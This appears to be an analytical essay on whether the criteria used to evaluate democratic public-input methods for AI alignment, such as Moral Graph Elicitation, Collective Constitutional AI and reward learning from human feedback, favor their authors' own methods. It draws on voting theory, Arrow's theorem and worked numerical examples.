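The reply is weaker when the reason offered for a criterion is itself the view in dispute. For example, one might prefer wiser values to popular ones because people learn morally in the way MGE assumes. A defender of voting who doubts this has no reason to accept the criterion without independent evidence. So the argument shows that a usable list can't be neutral in effect, but not that every criterion fails neutrality of justification, which has to be checked one criterion at a time.

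### Axioms for learning from human feedback

Voting theorists compare voting rules by *axioms*, which are precisely stated properties. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argued that people who train AI systems on conflicting opinions should also use voting theory. Axioms make good test cases for neutrality because they contain no vagueness that could hide a slanted definition.

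The standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends on the difference between their scores, $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Raters who disagree make this a voting rule in disguise. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data, and a separate score for every answer, training ranks the answers by

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

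This is the average share of raters who prefer $y$ to a randomly drawn rival, and it is essentially the *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | — | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | — | 100% | 0.70 |
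| C | 40% | 0% | — | 0.20 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest Borda score because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favors widely acceptable options, and that its critics complain it favors bland ones.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two axioms. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that when the majority's preferences between pairs form a consistent ranking, the rule returns that ranking. In the example, that ranking is A, B, C, and Borda fails because it returns a different one. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Borda passes this test, but a trained reward model can fail it.

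Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because they must also score answers that nobody has rated. In the simplest case, every answer has a list of features $\phi(y)$ and the model learns one set of weights $\theta$, so that $r(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle$. Changing a weight to correct one comparison also changes others. Because training minimizes the total error, the model may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit others that affect the total more. Ge and colleagues proved that such cases exist for the usual training loss and for a broad family of alternatives. As Halpern and colleagues report, Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that the failure also occurs in more complex reward models.

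The proof doesn't show how often this happens. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes how Ge and colleagues got their guarantees by adapting an existing voting rule to models of this kind. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than the standard linear model on synthetic and real preference data.

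Each axiom favors some methods, and people could object to each:

| Criterion | What it favors | Who might object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May's four conditions | Simple majority, for two options | People who want extra protection for minorities |
| Pairwise majority consistency | Rules that count majority wins between pairs | People who prefer broadly acceptable compromises |
| Smallest worst-case loss of average welfare | Maximal lotteries | People who don't think welfare should be averaged |
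| No effect from near-duplicates | Instant-runoff voting over Borda | Almost nobody, when a language model writes the options |
| Pareto optimality | Any rule that respects unanimity | People who worry that everyone may share a moral error |

The third row relies on a result that Halpern and colleagues report, using a standard model of rater error. If each rater makes one comparison, no rule has a better worst case than maximal lotteries as the ratings become more precise. This is a strong reason to use maximal lotteries if the goal is average welfare, but little reason otherwise. Pareto optimality comes closest to neutrality of justification, but it leaves most disputes unresolved because people are rarely unanimous.

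### Why pooling the criteria doesn't settle the matter

If each list is partial, one could put all the lists together. This would help with omissions, since a criterion that one proposer forgot may appear on another list. But someone would then have to turn the scores on many criteria into an overall verdict. Take three imaginary methods and three criteria, with rankings invented for the example:

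| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific guidance | Chatbot interviews | Citizens' assembly | Online vote |
| Low cost | Online vote | Chatbot interviews | Citizens' assembly |
| Public trust | Citizens' assembly | Online vote | Chatbot interviews |

Interviews beat the assembly on two of the three criteria, the assembly beats the online vote on two, and the online vote beats interviews on two, so counting criteria this way cannot rank the three methods.

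Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, shows that the trouble isn't peculiar to counting. It concerns rules that combine two or more rankings (but finitely many) of at least three options into one overall ranking. The overall ranking must compare every pair of options, with ties allowed, and be transitive, so that if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

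- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Pareto*: if every ranking puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each ranking orders X and Y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single ranking prevails on every pair whatever the others are.

Arrow had voters in mind, but the philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out in 2011 that the theorem also applies when scientists rank theories by several criteria. It applies in the same way when people rank methods of public input, with criteria in place of voters.

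One way out is to give up non-dictatorship and let one criterion come first. A procedure called Voting by Axioms, which *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) generalizes, similarly applies a list of axioms in a fixed order, and the first axiom that settles a case decides it. This always gives an answer if the last axiom settles every case, but someone has to choose the order. *Axiomatic Choice* also shows that when all the axioms concern procedures, their combination can imply a rule that violates the combined requirement in some cases.

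Another possible solution is to score the criteria instead of ranking them, with an exchange rate between, say, public trust and dollars per participant. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights. The paper applies this to AI constitutions, where somebody has to weigh the principles in each case, but a pooled criteria list has the same problem. If Berlin is right, two groups could weigh the same criteria differently without either making a mistake. That doesn't make every choice arbitrary, since people choose sensibly between careers without an exchange rate.

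Pooling would also add to the double-counting already in the Institute's list. Halpern and colleagues discuss a similar problem in reward learning, where adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores of other answers. Procaccia and colleagues corrected this by giving less weight to answers with many similar answers, but the correction depends on how one measures similarity. Someone would likewise have to decide whether "auditable" and "legible" in a pooled list are one criterion or two.

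One could instead keep only the criteria that everyone accepts. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* points out that as more people's values count, the overlap between them shrinks, until only words as abstract as "justice" remain. The same would probably happen to criteria. Everyone could also agree to prefer a method that does better than its rivals on every criterion. This is close to Pareto viability, which Libert and colleagues chose because the known impossibility results don't rule it out. Those results include a 2026 argument, by two of them and other colleagues, that no single system can be fairly aligned with several stakeholders. But the more criteria there are, the less likely it is that one method beats its rivals on all of them.

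### Whether richer information avoids the impasse

In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that a moral graph may get around impossibility results like Arrow's, though they leave the full argument to later work. The voting rules Arrow studied use only people's rankings of the options, while MGE also collects the values behind people's preferences, how those values relate, and the contexts in which they apply. They quote Amartya Sen, who thought the right response to Arrow was to give social choice more information.

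Sen's own results support part of this. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help unless those strengths can be compared between people. If people's welfare can be compared, several rules meet Arrow's other conditions, including one that adds up welfare and one that gives priority to the worst-off, so someone still has to choose among the rules.

Work on AI feedback follows the same pattern. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split evenly between two passionate camps. Two comparisons per rater are enough, under certain assumptions, to recover the distribution of rater types. But suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. More data wouldn't determine whether to add the values, which makes the answers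 equal, or multiply them, which rewards equality and so favors the first answer.

To prove its claim, the Institute would have to state exactly what participants can submit and what counts as a result. It would also have to restate Arrow's conditions for cards and edges, and show which of them MGE meets. PageRank probably fails independence, because the order of two values can depend on how many other values point to one of them. The Borda count also avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, and it uses only ordinary rankings. To be convincing, a proof would have to show that MGE avoids the theorem because of the information it uses about values.

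The proof would also have to deal with cycles. Suppose that a third of participants rank C as wiser than B and B as wiser than A, another third rank A above C and C above B, and the rest rank B above A and A above C. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds judge B wiser than A, two-thirds judge C wiser than B, and two-thirds judge A wiser than C. Collecting edges instead of votes doesn't prevent this. Adding contexts does if the three groups had different situations in mind, which may often be true. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle among 500 people, but they concede that their process has no way to handle cycles. Their claim is plausible as a prediction that cycles will be rare, but it doesn't yet get around Arrow's theorem.

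### Who chooses the criteria

If no expert's list is neutral, letting the public choose the criteria would not solve the problem, because organizers would still have to decide whom to invite, what to ask and how to count the answers. To show that they had decided well, they would need criteria for a good process, which is what the public was supposed to provide. Holding another consultation to choose those criteria would lead to the same problem. Countries have this problem too when they adopt a first constitution, because the people who vote to ratify it can't have got their right to vote from it.

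One response is to look for a voting rule that would choose itself. Voters who care only about outcomes can rank voting rules by the outcomes the rules would produce. A rule is *self-selective* if it picks itself when people use it to choose between itself and its rivals. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000), the economist Semih Koray proved that any rule that treats options alike, respects unanimity and selects itself against every possible set of rivals is a dictatorship. Koray and Arkadii Slinko later found that some other rules select themselves if a constitution first excludes inefficient rivals, but someone still has to decide what that constitution says.

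Even where such rules exist, selecting itself does little to recommend a rule, because it shows that the rule is consistent, and a bad rule can be consistent too. For example, if a group decides by simple majority and 60 percent of its members would rather require two-thirds, they can vote for the change. The 40 percent who preferred simple majority then can't reverse it, even if another 20 percent come to agree with them. A requirement of unanimity is harder still to remove, because it lasts as long as one person wants to keep it.

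A second response is to have people choose from behind a veil of ignorance, as in the experiments by Weidinger and colleagues. Each participant played a game with three computer-controlled players in which all four cut down trees in separate fields, some with many trees and others with few. An AI assistant could either help mostly in the dense fields, which produced the most wood overall, or help the players who were worst off. Participants who didn't know which field they would get were more likely to choose to have the assistant help the worst-off.

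To adapt this for criteria, people could choose and weight them before anyone had scored the methods, and without knowing whose method would benefit. This would help a lot with neutrality of intention, and it would be easy to do. But the experiment hid people's positions in a game, not their beliefs. Someone who thinks values are choice criteria will still think so behind this veil, and will define "fine-grained" accordingly. Rawls's version hides moral beliefs too, but no experiment can make people forget those. Weidinger and colleagues also chose the two principles on offer before the veil was applied.

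The third response is to start with provisional criteria and revise them. The first list might contain criteria that few people dispute, such as keeping out fake accounts and publishing the votes, and some contested ones, labeled as such. After each consultation, people could object to a criterion or propose another. The starting point would still not be neutral, but errors in the list would become easier to find and correct. Science and law both work roughly like this. This response seems the most promising of the three because it doesn't require anyone to solve the regress first.

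A list that people can amend still favors its first draft if changing a criterion takes a large majority, because whoever wrote that draft keeps much of the power. Criteria could instead expire after a fixed time unless a majority renews them, so that keeping one is no easier than dropping it.

How often to revise is a separate question. Freedman considers a jury made up of people recruited over the last $\omega$ periods, while the population's values shift by at most $\delta$ in each period. The gap between the jury's values and the population's current values is at most the sum of three errors: one from estimating each juror's values, one from having a limited number of jurors, and one from relying on old opinions. The last is at most

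$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, the jury can differ from the population by at most 0.10 with a window of 11 periods and at most 0.02 with a window of 3, but the longer window includes more people. A similar trade-off would apply to asking people which criteria they accept. The bound concerns only how closely the jury matches the population, so a jury that matched it perfectly could still share the population's moral errors.

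### What agreement on a procedure leaves open

Even if everyone accepted a procedure for choosing an AI system's values, such as one vote for each affected person, they would still have to decide who is affected. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* treats alignment as always relative to particular *principals*, the people on whose behalf a system acts or whose lives it affects. On this view, a system can be well aligned for some principals and badly aligned for others.

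One of its examples is software that predicts crime from past arrests. Arrest records partly measure where police have been, so the software can keep sending officers to the same neighborhoods, whose residents have the least power to correct it. A citywide vote on what the software should do might have a different result from a vote in those neighborhoods. Both votes could follow the agreed procedure, but the procedure doesn't determine which to hold.

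Freedman uses simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries to show how much such choices can matter. Juries of 30 voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, and Freedman repeated each vote with 200 random juries and four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules chose the same answer in 7 cases out of 9. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one question out of three.

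On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury's most frequent winner under plurality and instant-runoff voting was the answer favored by the simulated sixteenth-century jurors. Under Borda and Copeland's method, which counts majority wins between pairs, it was the answer favored by the twentieth-century jurors. This may be because the sixteenth-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the others did, which helps under rules that depend on first choices. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand and cautions that so few questions can't show how much the voting rule matters in general. Still, even if everyone in such a vote accepted a jury that ranks answers, the choice between two respectable counting rules could decide which century's view of marriage prevailed. Freedman also gave each century a third of the seats, a simple split, but a twenty-first-century voter might reasonably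 ask why sixteenth-century jurors should have any.

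## Does each list favor its author's method?

Suppose that 70 parents and 30 students vote on how a chatbot should respond when a student asks for help with an essay. They can approve as many of these statements as they like:

- A: The chatbot should refuse to help with the essay at all.
- B: The chatbot should suggest an outline but leave the writing to the student.
- C: The chatbot should find out what interests the student about the topic.

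The table shows how many people approve each statement. The bridging score multiplies the two groups' approval rates.

| Statement | Parents (of 70) | Students (of 30) | Total approval | Bridging score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 65 | 3 | 68 | 0.93 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| B | 40 | 18 | 58 | 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34 |
| C | 14 | 10 | 24 | 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.07 |

A wins on total approval, and B wins on bridging. Now suppose everyone also reads stories about people who moved from A to C and from B to C, and majorities say these people became wiser. If we treat each statement as a value, the moral graph has two arrows, both pointing to C, so C wins although it comes last on the other two counts. The same 100 people can produce all three results, because someone who passed over C in a quick vote may find it wiser after reading a story about it.

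A looks right if every participant should count equally. B looks right if smaller groups should have influence over matters that affect them, since A would impose on the 30 students a rule that 27 of them did not approve. C looks right if people's values should improve as they learn from each other. Even a single criterion, such as endorsement, can support two different winners, because 68 people endorse A before the stories but more than half might endorse C afterwards. Whoever chooses the criterion, or decides when to ask people what they endorse, therefore has a good deal of control over the result.

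Proposers can choose the criteria for judging their own method without abusing that control. It helps to ask whether they settled on the criteria before they saw how their method performed, and whether the method ever does badly on their list.

### Criteria, method and test in one paper

Klingefjord and colleagues are the most open to suspicion of favoring their own method, because one paper contains their criteria, their method and a test in which the method does well. They write that existing proposals fail at least one of the six criteria, while their method, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), is promising on all six. The timing adds to the suspicion, because the Institute published the criteria only after it had run its trial. It may have had the criteria in mind from the start, but outsiders can't check this.

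Klingefjord and colleagues list their criteria in the introduction, but they reject the main rivals before arguing for the criteria in detail. In a section on how values fit together, they set aside popular, average and bridging values because these represent "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". In the essay example, this is an argument for C over A and B. The argument assumes that wisdom has a forward edge and that people's judgments about stories can identify it, which a defender of voting might deny.

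The evidence that the moral graph is fine-grained comes mostly from its design. The paper doesn't report whether different people, given the same card and user message, would choose the same answer.

The list also leaves out some of MGE's weak points. According to the paper's limitations section, MGE takes time and effort from participants, uses computation that Polis doesn't need, and requires extra steps to train a model. It is reasonable to want a method that uses little time and computation and makes training easy, but the six criteria cover neither. If they did, Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI) would probably do better than MGE on both.

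How well a method scores on auditability depends on how the term is defined. Klingefjord and colleagues mark constitutions down because nobody can tell which principle led to a given answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts transparency as a strength of Constitutional AI, since the public can read a short list of principles and debate it. A moral graph with 85 values and 100 edges makes it easier to trace what led to an answer, but is probably harder for the public to read and debate.

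In the Institute's defense, Klingefjord and colleagues name the parts of legitimacy they didn't measure and admit that they have no answer to cycles. They credit CCAI with improving on the legitimacy of earlier constitutions, and accept that a company could make training on raters' comparisons more legitimate too. Their criteria can also count against MGE. Taking "robust" seriously, for example, means asking what a few paid participants could do to an edge. Their test of that criterion was gentle, but their definition of it isn't slanted.

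Some readers judged the list separately from the method. In the comments on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post announcing the work, one reader praised the criteria regardless of whether the technical solution worked. Another hoped that a dozen groups would work on the problem independently, and asked what happened to the results when the researchers varied the process.

The Institute's later work repeats the pattern. *Full-Stack Alignment* sets out three requirements for representing values and argues that preferences and free text struggle to meet them. It then proposes "thick models of value", which it defines as structured approaches that meet the requirements, so thick models succeed by definition. The paper concedes that these models are "still mostly theoretical". It also makes a fair point about rival approaches, which is that people could be asked to compare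 endless pairs of options, and choosing which pairs to use already requires a view about what matters.

### A list for a company that keeps the decision

OpenAI had no method of its own to promote in 2023, but it had an interest in the kind of input it received. Its factors suit online consultations on model behavior that produce results a company can use or ignore. A process would not rate higher under these factors for letting the public veto a model's release.

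Some factors are also suited to a particular kind of event. Trolls and off-topic comments are mainly problems for open online discussions, and OpenAI named Polis, Wikipedia and Twitter's Community Notes among its inspirations. Participants in MGE never talk to each other, so a moderator has little to do. A reviewer could count this in the method's favor or decide that the factor doesn't apply.

The grants are good evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to promote one method. OpenAI funded video deliberation, crowdsourced audits of AI models and mathematical work on representation, as well as the Institute's interviews. Rappler held some of its focus groups in person, despite OpenAI's stated preference for virtual processes. The teams' members came from 12 countries, and their backgrounds included law, journalism and peace-building.

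But all ten teams produced advice, so even a wide choice of methods could still favor one arrangement, in which the public advises and the company decides. OpenAI was fairly open about this limit. It said that AI raised questions beyond model behavior, including how its benefits are distributed, and that its experiments should complement government regulation, not replace it.

### Assemblies and social contracts

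The Collective Intelligence Project runs alignment assemblies, and its commitments favor that method. If public input must reach people with power, someone has to find a partner, agree on a question and carry the results back. An organization with contacts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Taiwan's digital ministry can do this more easily than a group of volunteers with better software. The Collective Intelligence Project also judges its own work generously when it says its pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic "showed that democracy can do a good job".

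"Assembly" is a loose term here, though, since it covers both a ranked survey of risks and the Polis consultation behind CCAI. Andresen reports that the organization's founders thought the right model might vary with the problem and wanted to run many pilots to find out what worked. Most of their own projects also fall short of their standards, because those projects had no binding force. The organization has even said that sharing AI companies' profits might do more good than assemblies, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to advertise them.

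Gabriel's criteria fit social contract theory, which justifies principles by whether people could agree to live under them. Two of his three routes to such principles come from Rawls. A utilitarian might prefer to start with the principles that would make people happiest. Someone who believes in moral truth might make truth the first criterion, even if few people would accept the resulting principles.

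Still, his criterion about moral error is a problem for contract theory, and he finds faults with all three routes. Since he published the list before CCAI and MGE existed, he can't have designed it to favor either.

Gabriel has since worked on methods. He co-authored STELA, a Google DeepMind project that *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) lists among the AI industry's experiments with public input. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which has more than thirty authors including Gabriel, gives contract-based models of moral reasoning as an example of thick models of value. So by 2025 the Institute's preferred category, thick models of value, included his approach as well as its own.

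### Ties among the proposers

The people behind these lists often worked together or commented on each other's drafts, as their own acknowledgments and author lists record:

| Person | Ties |
| --- | --- |
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | They founded the Collective Intelligence Project, OpenAI's partner on public input. OpenAI thanked both in its 2023 announcement. |
| Ryan Lowe | OpenAI thanked him in 2023 and 2024. He co-wrote the Institute's paper and did most of that work while employed at OpenAI. |
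| Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee | They wrote OpenAI's 2024 account of the grants. The Institute's paper thanks both for feedback and support. |
| Aviv Ovadya | OpenAI thanked him in 2023 and 2024, and the Institute thanked him for feedback. He is the first author of the Democracy Levels paper. |
| Joe Edelman | He co-wrote the Institute's paper and gave feedback on the Democracy Levels paper. |
| Iason Gabriel | He co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* with Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord. |

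OpenAI's program also supported the Institute's paper. None of this is improper. Few people worked on the subject in 2023, so it made sense for them to ask each other for comments. An acknowledgment doesn't show that the person named agreed with the text or changed it.

The ties do affect how much we can learn when the lists agree. Suppose that a proposer has a 60 percent chance of including a criterion that really matters and a 30 percent chance of including one that doesn't. Seeing the criterion on one list doubles the odds that it matters. Seeing it on four independent lists multiplies the odds by

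$$2^4 = 16$$

If we started with even odds, we would now be about 94 percent confident. But if all four proposers took the criterion from the same conversation, the odds only double, and we should be about 67 percent confident.

The four lists are only partly independent of one another. Gabriel wrote first, so he didn't take his criteria from the other three, but Klingefjord and colleagues cite his paper and may have learned from it. When two lists share only a word, such as "robust", the proposers may not agree on anything substantive.

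The Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI were partners, but only the Collective Intelligence Project asks for public input that compels action. They had plenty of chances to clear up a misunderstanding, so they probably either disagree about how much power the public should have or have different interests at stake.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

Researchers can limit their own freedom by publishing their hypotheses and measures before they collect data. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, did this for a method in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Each of 746 Americans took part in three processes for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities:

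- *Direct discussion*: the participant debates with four AI agents that play invented people.
- *Pluralistic agents*: an agent interviews the participant, then speaks for them in the debate.
- *Single AI*: one model interviews the participant and writes the policy alone.

The researchers had developed the agent process, but they preregistered a prediction that direct discussion would beat it. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. It is reassuring that they predicted and reported this result about their own method.

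They still had some freedom in how to describe the result. Their abstract says that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. The study had four measures, though, and the share varies a lot between them. The figures in the middle columns are standardized differences, and the 58 and 40 percent follow from them:

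| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Comparison at the end of the study | 0.33 | 0.57 | About 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | About 40% |

The preregistered hypotheses were about which process people would rate higher, not about how much of the gap the agents would close.

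Fixing a measure in advance also doesn't make it the right one. Anthis and colleagues reported a less favorable result from a separate experiment with simulated people. Agents had more influence on the budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on other models. Someone who cares about procedural fairness in Gabriel's sense would see this as a serious problem, but a participant may rate the process as fair without knowing about it.

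Another option is to borrow criteria that are older than the method. Bell and colleagues took clarity, coherence and generality from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and fairness and consensus from Rawls. Neither man could have written his criteria to favor a method for AI. But Bell and colleagues still chose which criteria to borrow and which single rival constitution to include in their test.

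### Outside evaluators

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published comparison of MGE with CCAI or another rival by people who had no part in developing either. Anthis and colleagues tested neither. Gelauff observes that publications comparing digital methods are rare, and names one that compares Polis with the participation platform Decidim in a student assembly and another that contrasts six decision-making platforms.

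Two other studies come close. Venkat's 2024 trial, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, randomly assigned three kinds of summary to a nationally representative sample. People felt better represented by a summary from an algorithm based on social choice theory than by the one from Polis. The trial is a fair test of ways to summarize a consultation, but it did not compare ways to run one. *C3AI* (2025) pooled 495 items from sources that included Anthropic's constitution, CCAI and psychological theories, and turned a selection of them into principles. Because researchers had edited CCAI's finished constitution, *C3AI* used the participants' original statements instead. It therefore compares principles rather than the processes that produced them.

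Outsiders can notice problems that developers have little reason to look for. Gelauff found that one can't reproduce the opinion groups in a Polis export from the votes alone, partly because the software starts each calculation from the previous one. The groups therefore depend on how the conversation unfolded as well as on the final votes. Polis would have trouble meeting a criterion that required outsiders to be able to recompute the result.

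But outsiders have preferences too. Gelauff is affiliated with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which works on a rival tradition of public input, although he did this study in a personal capacity. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) faults CCAI for offering no formal guarantees and for not drawing on established results from social choice theory. Anyone might want a guarantee, but the second complaint mostly matters to people in that field. Ovadya and colleagues call their framework agnostic about the kind of democratic process, yet they rely mainly on deliberative examples and make the quality of deliberation one of its three dimensions. Having several evaluators from different traditions would be better than looking for one with no views.

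### Joint tests and scores on every list

Rivals could also design a test together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. The Institute and a group that prefers Polis might agree on a topic, a sample and measures, and each could write down beforehand what result would change its mind. People who took part in neither process would then judge the results without knowing which method produced them. Nobody appears to have published such a test of these methods.

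The two groups would soon have to argue about resources. If both methods had the same number of participants, MGE would get more time and computation. If both had the same budget, Polis could probably recruit more people. Each choice helps one side, so the groups should run both versions. Having to settle the disagreement in advance would at least make it visible to everyone else.

A cheaper remedy is to score every method on every list. Suppose that P's method gets 8 on P's list and 5 on Q's, while Q's method gets 6 on P's list and 7 on Q's. P's method leads by 2 at home and trails by 2 away:

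$$(8 - 6) - (5 - 7) = 4$$

If the two lists used comparable scales and neither gave its author's method an advantage, the result would be 0. Nobody has comparable scores for the real methods, but a rough reading of the evidence looks like this:

| List | Collective Constitutional AI | Moral Graph Elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Fairly easy to follow, and developers trained a model on the result | Worked online, but GPT-4's many roles make it harder to follow |
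| Klingefjord and colleagues | More legitimate than a company's constitution, but too vague | Promising on all six criteria, by their own tests |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Had a company partner that used the result in an experiment | Had OpenAI's funding, but no promise that OpenAI would use the graph |
| Gabriel | Can't correct a moral error that every group shares | Lets people learn from each other, but the stories may favor some values |

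Each method does best on the list written by people who helped build it. This may reflect bias, but they may also have designed the method to meet criteria they already held. People who want specific guidance will try to build a method that provides it, and people who want influence will look for a partner with power. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on a new, larger moral graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer it. Before releasing results from a project like that, they could publish the tests they plan to use, along with a few chosen by supporters of CCAI, so that readers could check that the tests were published before the results.
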